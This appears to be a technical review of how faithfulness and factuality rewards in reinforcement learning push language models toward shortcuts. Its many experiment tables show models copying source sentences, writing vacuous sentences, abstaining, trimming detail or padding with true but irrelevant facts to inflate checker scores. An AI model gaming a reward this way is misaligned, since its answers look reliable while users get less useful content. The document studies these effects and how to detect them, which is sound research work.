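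R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The human labels show what a perfect checker would pay. They put s_c at 0.981 and s_a at 0.878, a gap of 0.103.

- If a fifth of the sentences are copied, R = 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103 ≈ 0.90.
- If seven tenths are copied, R = 0.878 + 0.7 × 0.103 ≈ 0.95.

The reward rises by five points although no authored sentence has become more reliable. To gain as much without copying more, the model would have to cut the error rate of its authored sentences from 12.2% to about 5.8%, which is much harder to learn than copying.

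Under the checker that Pham and colleagues used as the reward, the gap on the training questions ranged from 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B. Even gaps this small can matter under GRPO if they are consistent. Training on this reward made models copy more in several runs, as the next section describes.

The calculation assumes that s_c and s_a stay the same as copying increases, but they may change, for example if a model replaces its riskiest sentences with copied ones first. A pooled gap can also mislead if some tasks lead to both more copying and fewer errors. RAGTruth includes news summaries, answers to web questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, which may differ in both respects. Pham and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question, and found that those with more copying received higher rewards for every model on every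 set.

### Two explanations for the gap

Even a perfect checker would accept copied sentences more often if authored sentences contained more errors. For either kind of sentence, let e be the share that really lacks support, f the share of supported sentences that the checker wrongly rejects, and m the share of unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepts. The acceptance rate is then

s = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·m

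As an invented example, take the human error rates above and suppose the checker rejects 15% of sound authored sentences and 3% of sound copied ones. Suppose it also accepts 30% of unsupported authored sentences and 50% of unsupported copied ones. Then s_a is about 0.78 and s_c about 0.96, a gap of 0.18. Real errors account for 0.10 of the gap, and the checker's mistakes account for the other 0.08.

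The two parts need different remedies. A better checker would remove the 0.08 but not the 0.10, so the reward would still favour copying. The 0.08 does separate harm by lowering the scores of sentences that the model paraphrased correctly.

Ladhak and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both have human labels, which are the best evidence for real errors. But these labels may still overstate the difference between copied and paraphrased text. Worledge and colleagues found that checking a paraphrase takes longer than checking a quotation, so a hurried annotator may fail to find the evidence for a sound paraphrase and mark it as unsupported.

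Pham and colleagues also sorted authored sentences by how closely they resembled the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. Its higher acceptance rate for text close to the source therefore doesn't depend on the five-word rule for copying. But sentences further from the source may also contain more errors, so this result can't show whether the checker favours similar wording or correctly rejects more errors.

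### Evidence that checkers rely on overlap

Testing whether a checker favours copied text requires comparing its verdicts with human judgments at different levels of copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) did this for two checkers, FactCC and DAE, in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, using human ratings of 16 summarization systems. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings but at 0.76 with density, a measure of how long the copied passages are. FactCC's correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Although density doesn't measure meaning, it predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC.

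This reliance on overlap caused the most errors among good systems. Across all pairs of systems, DAE picked the more faithful one 80% of the time. Among systems that people rated as highly faithful and that copied less, it was right only 38% of the time, which is below chance. A new checker, trained so that density could not be predicted from its internal representation of a summary, was right 59% of the time on the same group and 85% overall. Since ignoring overlap improved accuracy, the older checkers had been using it as a poor substitute for comparing the summary with its source.

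The BEGIN benchmark, which Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, contains about 12,000 chatbot replies, each with a background passage. Annotators labelled every reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic. The researchers also divided the replies by density, a measure of how heavily they copied from the passage. On every metric they tested this way, unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies that used new wording. This is unsurprising for the metrics that count shared words, but it also held for Q², which turns a reply into questions and looks for the answers in the passage. Q² still separated supported from unsupported replies when both copied little.

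Those checkers are old, and the chatbots used models such as GPT-2. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five newer checkers on 11 collections of human-labelled claims. One was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Pham and colleagues used for their reward. Godbole and Jia measured overlap between a claim and its source as the share of the claim's word pairs that also occur in the source. All five checkers rejected more supported claims when overlap was low and accepted more unsupported claims when it was high. In summarization and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap.

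Error rates also varied widely between datasets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected 5.5% of supported claims in summaries of recent news but 46.8% in ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. A developer checking a new kind of document therefore can't rely on a published error rate.

Splitting long sources also biases the checker against claims that combine information from different parts of a source. When Godbole and Jia had the same checker read documents in 500-token pieces, its average rate of wrong rejections rose from 16.0% to 20.5%, and its rate on a set of claims from Wikipedia rose from 15.7% to 35.7%. The checker was more likely to change its verdict to "unsupported" when a claim's words came from different pieces.

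### Does rewording alone lower the score?

Claims with little overlap may differ from other claims in more than wording, for instance by combining several facts. A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only the words. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite human-written summaries without changing their meaning, and scored them before and after. In another version it inserted a source sentence that had nothing to do with the summary's main ideas. These are average scores for three of the six checkers on summaries of court judgments:

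| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | With an added source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's and SummaC-Conv's scores by more than a quarter on legal text, but had little effect on any of the three checkers' scores on science fiction stories or scientific papers. Adding an irrelevant source sentence usually raised the score, though not for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on legal text. Much of that rise may occur because the final score is an average over sentences, so one sentence that passes easily raises it, just as a larger ρ raises R.

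Paraphrasing the summaries barely changed Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average score in any of the three collections, while Godbole and Jia found that it rejects more supported claims when overlap is low. Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict. The original summaries were already largely in their writers' own words, so the rewrites may have replaced one paraphrase with another. Some sentences' scores may also have risen while others fell, leaving the average about the same. And the low-overlap claims in the other study may simply have been harder to verify. Neither study measured how rewording a copied sentence changes its score, and that rewording is what a faithfulness reward might discourage.

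### A procedure to run before training

A developer can measure that directly, along with the size of the gap and its causes. The sample sizes below are suggestions.

1. **Collect answers.** Have the untrained model write eight answers to each of a few hundred realistic questions. Label each sentence as copied or authored by the five-word rule from the previous section. Set abstentions aside, and count vacuous sentences separately, because they are usually authored and easy to accept, so they can hide a gap.
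2. **Measure the gap.** Run the checker with the same threshold and document splitting that training will use, and calculate s_c − s_a. To estimate the margin of error, resample whole questions instead of single sentences, because sentences from the same answer tend to resemble each other.
3. **Compare answers to the same question.** Take the highest-scoring of the eight answers and compare its copy share with the average of all eight, averaging over ties. Pham and colleagues found that picking the best answer raised copying for every model on every set. This is a cheap preview of what GRPO would reinforce.
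4. **Get human labels.** Draw 100 sentences from each of four groups: copied and accepted, copied and rejected, authored and accepted, authored and rejected. Hide the checker's verdicts from the annotators, then weight the results by the true size of each group.
5. **Reword copied sentences.** Take 200 copied sentences that annotators have confirmed as supported, paraphrase them, and have a person confirm that the meaning is unchanged. Then compare how often the checker accepts the two versions.
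6. **Plant errors.** Change one detail in each copied sentence, such as a date or a name, and count how many the checker still accepts.

To illustrate the weighting in step 4, suppose the checker rejects 15% of authored sentences. Annotators find that 40 of the 100 rejected sentences were supported and that 5 of the 100 accepted ones were not. The real error rate is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 13%, so about 87% of authored sentences are supported. The checker wrongly rejected 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%, of all authored sentences, which is about 7% of the supported ones. Repeating the calculation for copied sentences gives every term in the formula for s.

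For step 5, the footbridge passage contains the sentence "An inspection had found corrosion in two of its steel hangers." A paraphrase might read, "Inspectors discovered that two of the bridge's steel hangers had corroded." If the checker rejects 20 of 200 paraphrases whose originals it accepted, and accepts 4 whose originals it rejected, acceptance has fallen by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The human check matters because language models make mistakes when they reword text. When Mujahid and colleagues asked for rewrites using logically equivalent negations, one rewrite changed a claim that reliable performance "remains unsolved" to a claim that unreliable performance "remains solved".

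Another test is to add words that carry no information to a summary and see whether its score rises. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added the phrase "the document discusses". They chose it by looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. If the phrase raises scores, a model could learn to use it as filler.

If human labels show a gap but rewording has no effect, the checker is probably sound and the problem lies in the reward, so the developer needs to stop rewarding copied sentences. If rewording lowers acceptance, the developer should first try another checker or give the current one longer passages of the source. Adjusting the threshold can also help. On RAGTruth's web questions, Godbole and Jia chose the threshold that best matched human labels for one system, which reduced the average error in a checker's estimate of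 how often systems made unsupported claims from 14.4 points to 3.4. But a threshold can give the right overall rate while the checker still rejects too many authored sentences and accepts too many copied ones, so the developer has to recalculate the error rates for each kind of sentence after every adjustment.

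## What faithfulness training does to copying

When a checker accepts copied sentences more often than a model's own, a faithfulness reward favors copying. The effect on copying varied widely between experiments. One model nearly doubled the share of its output that it copied, a news summarizer's share hardly changed, and a third model almost stopped copying because it had learned an easier way to earn the reward. The experiments differed in the starting model, how strongly training kept the model close to that starting point, answer length, and whether the reward scored whole answers or single sentences.

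### Labellers who preferred copying

Models can learn to copy without any faithfulness reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. Human labellers picked the best of four summaries of the same text, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the summarizer to score well with the second model, under a KL penalty.

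Some runs started from plain GPT-2, and others from a GPT-2 first trained on human-written summaries. The researchers themselves checked the accuracy of 30 summaries from each dataset.

| Starting model | Whole sentences copied, TL;DR | Whole sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

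Copying was the easiest way for this model to be accurate. Under the labelling instructions, a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but copying wasn't listed as a fault. Before this training, only 6 of GPT-2's 30 summaries in each collection were accurate. It sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers chose them and training made them more common.

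Labellers may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since matching words is faster than comparing meanings. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary 89% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the labellers were not judging quality as intended. Some of the preference may have been fair, though, because the researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, and a human-written summary could mention things that the labellers could not check.

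Starting from human-written summaries greatly reduced copying, but the resulting model was often wrong. It swapped names and merged sentences that did not belong together. Labellers preferred the copying model at least 74% of the time. Current models paraphrase far better than GPT-2 did, so copying gives them a smaller advantage.

### An entailment reward with little extra copying

Roit and colleagues rewarded faithfulness directly, and copying rose only slightly. They started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model already trained to write XSum summaries, which are the opening sentences of BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues had found that the rest of the article supports only about a fifth of these sentences, so most of the summaries the model learned from contained unsupported details.

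For a complete summary, the reward is

reward = (1 − α) × log P + α × log(π₀ ÷ π)

P is an entailment classifier's probability that the article supports the summary. π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model would write that summary. The second term averages out to minus the KL divergence, so a larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point. Taking the logarithm of P heavily penalizes summaries that the classifier confidently rejects, because raising P from 1% to 10% increases the reward as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

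The researchers trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2. They also sampled summaries less randomly from the second, so the two versions differ in more than α. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model. Below, "attribution" is the share of ratings in which the rater said the article supported everything in the summary, and "salience" is the share in which the rater said the summary contained the important information.

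| Model | Classifier accepts | Coverage | Density | Length (tokens) | Attribution | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |

With α = 0.1, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and attribution by 29, so people confirmed nearly all of the improvement. They were much stricter than the classifier about the level, however, and accepted 57% of summaries where it accepted 95%. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles. Coverage rose by six points and density by about a quarter. (Roit and colleagues found copied fragments with a different program from the one in *Newsroom*, so these densities are comparable only with each other.)

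To see what the model had learned, the researchers followed summaries of 200 articles through training with α = 0.2. They inspected 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict, usually from rejection to acceptance. Some summaries had changed in more than one way:

- In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail. One early summary said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter", and a later version left out the suspected offence.
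- In 16 cases it had changed the main claim.
- In 13 cases it had replaced a detail with something broader. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became astronauts who had "returned to Earth".
- In 8 cases it had swapped one person or detail for another.

Copying is not among these categories. The model mostly became more faithful by being less specific.

Copying changed even less when the starting model already copied heavily. On TL;DR, the classifier accepted 94.1% of summaries before training and 99.4% after, while coverage rose from 91.4% to 92.9% and density from 3.9 to 4.1. Roit and colleagues also scored summaries from a later model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Those summaries had 89.2% coverage and a density of 3.6, slightly below the supervised model's, so preference training doesn't always lead to the heavy copying that Ziegler and colleagues saw.

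With the same settings as the α = 0.2 run, a T5 with 220 million parameters collapsed into summaries about half as long as the reference summaries, while models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can better raise the classifier's score while keeping the KL penalty low. They also suggest that a larger starting model gives lower probabilities to uninformative or copied summaries, which makes the KL penalty a better safeguard against them. The small model avoided collapse in another run, for which they adjusted the sampling temperature because of this instability, and its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens.

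### How much of the gain copying could explain

The rise in attribution was probably too large for copying to explain. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how much faithfulness a model gains from copying alone. They did not retrain the model. Instead, they changed how it chose its words, by multiplying a summary's probability by

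2^(−L² ÷ h²)

for every copied fragment of L words. If h is 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Inverting the factor encourages copying instead. The researchers applied 17 combinations of model and setting to 600 articles each and collected human judgments of all the resulting summaries.

A BART model trained on XSum wrote faithful summaries 45.3% of the time with its normal settings. The setting that most strongly encouraged copying raised its density from 2.4 to 5.8 but its faithfulness by only about eight points, to 53.7%. Roit and colleagues gained 29 points with a density increase of about a quarter. The studies used different models and raters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of Roit and colleagues' improvement on XSum came from something other than copying, such as leaving out doubtful details.

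Dreyer and colleagues also compared models at the same level of copying. They scored abstractiveness from 0% to 100%, based on the share of a summary's short word sequences that appear in its source and the longest sequence the two have in common. At 50% abstractiveness, a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail was faithful 84.4% of the time and the XSum model 56.7%. Copying less therefore doesn't fully explain why the XSum model was less faithful, and training could make a model like that much more faithful without making it copy more.

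Copying can fall slightly when a model is trained with an entailment reward. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) had their classifier compare each generated sentence with the human-written summary instead of the article. Copying a sentence from the article then raises the score only if the human-written summary supports it. They also multiplied the score by the ratio of the generated summary's length to the human-written summary's length, because very short sentences had been getting misleadingly high scores. The share of four-word sequences that did not appear in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. A reward for overlap with the human-written summary raised it almost as much, to 10.2%, so the fall in copying may not be due to the entailment reward. This design also needs a human-written summary for every document, which removes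 a major advantage of training for faithfulness.

### A test for vacuous sentences

Longer answers give a model more ways to raise its score, because it can change the mix of sentences. One way is to write vacuous sentences, which Pham and colleagues detect with the checker. They run it a second time on each authored sentence, with the user's question in place of the passages. If the checker still gives a probability of at least one half, they count the sentence as vacuous. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous when the question is about a song.

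The test needs only one extra call to the checker per authored sentence, but its results will be wrong whenever the checker is. It could also wrongly penalize answers to yes-or-no questions. If a user asks whether the Mill Lane footbridge is closed, "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed" is a complete answer, yet a checker might accept it based on the wording of the question. A developer whose users ask many such questions should check a sample by hand.

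### One model, five ways of training it

Pham and colleagues used five methods to train Qwen3.5-9B to raise R, the share of supported sentences. The training questions came from RAGTruth and from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for answers several sentences long. They prompted the model to answer in its own words and to say so if the passages lacked the answer. The figures below are for 948 ASQA questions not used in training.

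| Training | R | Expected answers found | Copy share | Words | Abstentions | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 20.2% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 16.9% |
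| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 59.7 | 6.1% | 21.5% |

"Vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question. An answer counts as an abstention only if every sentence in it declines to answer. "Expected answers found" is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answers.

Trained with plain GRPO and no KL penalty, the model learned to copy about a sentence and stop, even though it was told to use its own words. By the end of training, 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%. The answers became short within the first quarter, and copy share passed 70% around the middle. Abstentions disappeared, so this training can make a model copy far too much without making it decline more questions.

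A developer who looked only at the reliability of the model's own sentences could easily miss the problem. A second checker, not used in training, accepted 82.5% of these sentences before training and 96.1% after. But the trained model wrote very few of them, and it may have kept only the easiest ones.

In GRPO training, a KL penalty at the usual weight of 0.04 kept the amount of copying almost exactly where it started. The model instead raised R by giving shorter, emptier answers and abstaining more than twice as often.

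**A copy penalty.** The reward was R − λ × copy share, with the KL penalty still in place. Pham and colleagues set λ to 0.071, the gap in acceptance rates reported for this model in the previous section, so that a copied sentence should receive no more reward than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. An abstention contains hardly any copied text, and the checker often accepts it. Many abstentions may also count as vacuous, which would help explain why the two rates are so close.

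The small penalty probably had such a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When all eight answers to a question have an R of 1, the penalty makes their scores differ slightly, and the division turns these differences into full-sized advantages.

Pham and colleagues used DPO on pairs of answers from the untrained model, marking the answer with the higher R as preferred. Copy share rose by 15 points, even though they did not select for copying. Long and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately with a few hundred questions.

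**DPO with copy-matched pairs.** The two answers in each pair now differed by no more than 0.02 in copy share and one sentence in length. Copy share still rose by six points. The checker also gives higher scores to authored sentences that stay close to the passages, so choosing the better-supported answer may teach a model to stay close to the source's wording even when both answers copy the same amount verbatim. This was the mildest of the five results, but it brought the smallest gain in R.

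Plain GRPO had the opposite effect on copying in Llama-3.1-8B. R rose from 87.3% to 99.8%, while copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The model had learned to write sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its answers averaged fewer than eight words and contained only 0.5% of the expected short answers, a failure that a developer who monitored only copying would have missed.

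Each of these results comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences and may have influenced which shortcut each model learned. The experiments date from October 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated them yet.

### Why GRPO reinforces copied and sound sentences alike

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so it can make a copied sentence more probable if the answer scores high, or a sound sentence less probable if the answer scores low. To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would change the probability of each of about 150,000 sentences that four untrained models had written in answer to questions from four collections. "Grounded" sentences are authored, not vacuous, and supported by the passages.

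| Kind of sentence | More probable | Less probable | No change | More probable, among those that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Grounded | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Authored but unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

Sentences marked "no change" come from answers whose score equalled the average for their question. Among the other sentences, training reinforces grounded ones only slightly more often than copied ones. It also reinforces more than half of the vacuous ones.

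Copying is the safer choice on average, even though grounded sentences do slightly better than copied ones in the table, because a sentence the model writes itself may turn out to be unsupported. When the grounded and unsupported rows are combined, training reinforces about 61% of the non-vacuous authored sentences that change, compared with 72% of the copied ones. These percentages pool different models and collections, so the difference for any one of them may be larger or smaller.

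Giving each sentence its own advantage, by comparing it with other sentences, would make the training signal more precise. Pham and colleagues calculated advantages per answer and per sentence, using the same rule for which sentences earn credit, and correlated both with a second checker's verdicts on authored sentences. The correlation was 0.07 when every sentence took its answer's advantage and 0.21 when each had its own, which is still weak.

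### What determines how much copying rises

**Regularization** limits both copying and the improvement. In Roit and colleagues' two main runs, the stronger penalty cut the rise in density from 0.19 to 0.12 and the rise in the classifier's acceptance rate from 31 points to 19, a reduction of a little over a third in each case. Pham and colleagues argue that no weight of the KL penalty can remove the shortcuts without also removing the gain in R. Their own results don't fully match this claim. The penalty removed the whole increase in Qwen3.5-9B's copying and only a little over half of its gain in R, but it added abstentions. A developer who strengthens the penalty to stop copying therefore needs to check for other shortcuts too.

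The starting model affects how much a model copies or abstains after training. The GPT-2 that had learned from human-written summaries copied far less after preference training than plain GPT-2 did. The models that Pham and colleagues trained with the KL penalty also differed on ASQA. Copy share rose by about five percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and nine in Llama-3.2-3B. It fell by about six points in Qwen3.5-4B, but the share of questions that model declined rose from 6% to 28%.

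**Output length** matters because R is a fraction. An XSum summary is a single sentence, so the model can't raise its score by mixing in copied sentences or dropping weak ones. It can only change the sentence itself, and in the inspected summaries it removed or blurred details. A 74-word answer has several sentences, so the model can copy some and delete others. This may explain much of why copying rose so much more in Qwen3.5-9B than in T5. But the two experiments also differed in task, checker and algorithm, and no published experiment has varied length alone.

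Rewarding each sentence instead of the whole answer changes how much a model abstains and copies. Pham and colleagues also rewarded each sentence separately for being supported, with the KL penalty in place. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B then declined 7.3% of questions, compared with 14.7% under the whole-answer reward, and wrote slightly longer answers. But its copy share was higher, at 42.3% instead of 39.3%, because a copied sentence still earned full credit.

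Rewarding smaller units can also encourage padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that write out their reasoning before answering from a document. When the final answer was correct, the models received +1 for each reasoning sentence that a checker found faithful to the document and −1 for each other sentence. They began to add sentences that were correct but contributed nothing. Each extra sentence could bring another full reward, whereas an extra safe sentence raises a fraction such as R only if the answer contains a weaker one.

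To discourage padding, Nie and colleagues reduced the reward for a faithful sentence that closely resembled an earlier one, with a larger reduction each time the model returned to the same point. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing this penalty lowered average answer accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1% and faithfulness from 79.8% to 77.9%, so the padding did only modest harm. The penalty compares a sentence with the model's earlier sentences and not with the document, so it doesn't discourage copying from the source. To do that, the reward has to treat copied sentences differently. The method that Pham and colleagues propose gives copied sentences no credit, and it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's copy share on ASQA to 28.6%.

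## What it does to length and detail

A model can also raise a faithfulness reward by saying less. In the experiment described in the previous section, GRPO without a KL penalty made Qwen3.5-9B's answers much shorter and less complete. But the model also copied more, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop in completeness came from length alone.

The effect on length and detail is easier to see in experiments with factuality rewards. In most of them, the model answers from memory, so it has no source to copy, and a checker compares each claim with web pages. The scoring formulas are much like those for faithfulness. But a model answering from memory usually gets more claims wrong than one reading a source, so leaving things out can raise its score more.

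### How the formula affects length

If an answer makes T claims and the checker finds S of them supported, its precision is S ÷ T, which is R counted in claims. A detailed answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 therefore has a lower precision (0.9) than an answer with a single safe, supported claim (1).

Adding 1 to the denominator reverses that order. The single claim then scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 and the detailed answer 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86.

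F1@K instead combines precision with a rough measure of completeness:

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in answers from several models. Recall then measures quantity, because it doesn't depend on which facts the answer includes.

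If a response scores 1 when all its claims pass and 0 otherwise, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, the expected score for n claims is 0.95ⁿ, or about 0.77 for 5 claims and 0.49 for 14.

| Answer | S ÷ T | S ÷ (1 + T) | F1@20 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20 claims, 18 supported | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same 20, plus 10 true but irrelevant claims | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 |

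In the last row, irrelevant facts raise the first three scores, because adding a claim raises precision whenever that claim is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. If 10 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, the model can raise precision from 0.50 to 0.67 by deleting five unsupported claims or by adding ten supported ones. A precision reward can therefore make answers shorter or longer.

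Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the threshold for a new claim from S ÷ T to S ÷ (1 + T). After a single supported claim, the next one raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be supported. With 18 of 20 claims supported, the threshold falls only from 90% to 86%. The change therefore discourages one-line answers but makes little difference to long ones.

### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

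An influential early attempt to balance these pressures used a separate reward for each. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a T5 model to answer ASQA questions from supplied passages, so this experiment does involve a source. Annotators marked three kinds of fault in the model's answers, and three reward models learned to predict their judgments:

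- The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- The fact model scores each sentence in a similar way, according to whether the passages bear it out.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which is lower if information is missing.

The researchers added the three rewards together with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, then removed one at a time to see what each contributed. They never trained on one reward alone, so the results don't show what each would do by itself.

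| Rewards used | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without fact | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, answers grew by three quarters, and the model copied a lot from the passages. Without the fact reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made many things up. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information, though they were only 8% shorter than with all three rewards.

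That small drop is probably due partly to the fact reward adding up sentence scores instead of averaging them. Adding them up can encourage padding, as with the sentence-level rewards in the previous section, but here the relevance reward limited the padding.

Wu and colleagues controlled length by changing only the relevance weight. A weight of 0.4 gave an average length of 75, and a weight of 0.2 gave 110. The shorter answers were less complete and less factual, with 76% of sentences judged factual compared with 86% for the longer ones. Over 80% of the factual errors that annotators found were in direct answers to the question, not in background information. A model that avoids risky claims may therefore drop the answer and keep the background.

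### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers from memory:

reward = S ÷ (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × preference

The first term measures precision, and the second measures detail. Preference is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. To count S and T, the researchers used VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims from an answer and looks for web pages that support them.

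Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on examples of careful reasoning, then trained with a variant of GRPO. Across six sets of questions, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims rose by 23%, from 23.5 to 29.0. In 54.4% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

The model with these results had λ set to 0, so the separate detail term played no part in the published gain in detail. Other versions show what each term did:

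| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
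| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row is surprising because training on the precision term alone increased the number of supported claims. The loss of detail came earlier, in the first stage of fine-tuning, for which the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept the most precise one. That raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of supported claims above 23.5.

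Just under half of the claims were still unsupported, so almost any safe statement would raise the average. That is a likelier explanation for this growth than the extra 1 in the denominator, which barely matters for answers with about 30 claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question, and the fall in the preference rate fits that. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail but made the answers even less popular. On inspection, these answers contained more true but irrelevant general statements.

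In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The preference term is meant to prevent answers like this.

Starting precision may also help explain why the answers here grew while Qwen3.5-9B's, described in the previous section, shrank. The checker already accepted 87% of Qwen3.5-9B's sentences before training, so fewer of the sentences it might add could raise its average. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues don't report a run with plain S ÷ T for comparison.

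### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. A checker compared the model's whole answer with the most relevant extracts and returned 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The reward doesn't penalize claims that the extracts don't mention, so it is more lenient than one that requires support for every claim.

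The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL penalty. On two sets of questions that call for long answers, the average share of claims that were incorrect fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

Answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, also became shorter. Their length-adjusted win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%. Training with a continuous reward, the share of supported claims, cut that rate to 42.2%. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that this reward led to vaguer answers and irrelevant facts.

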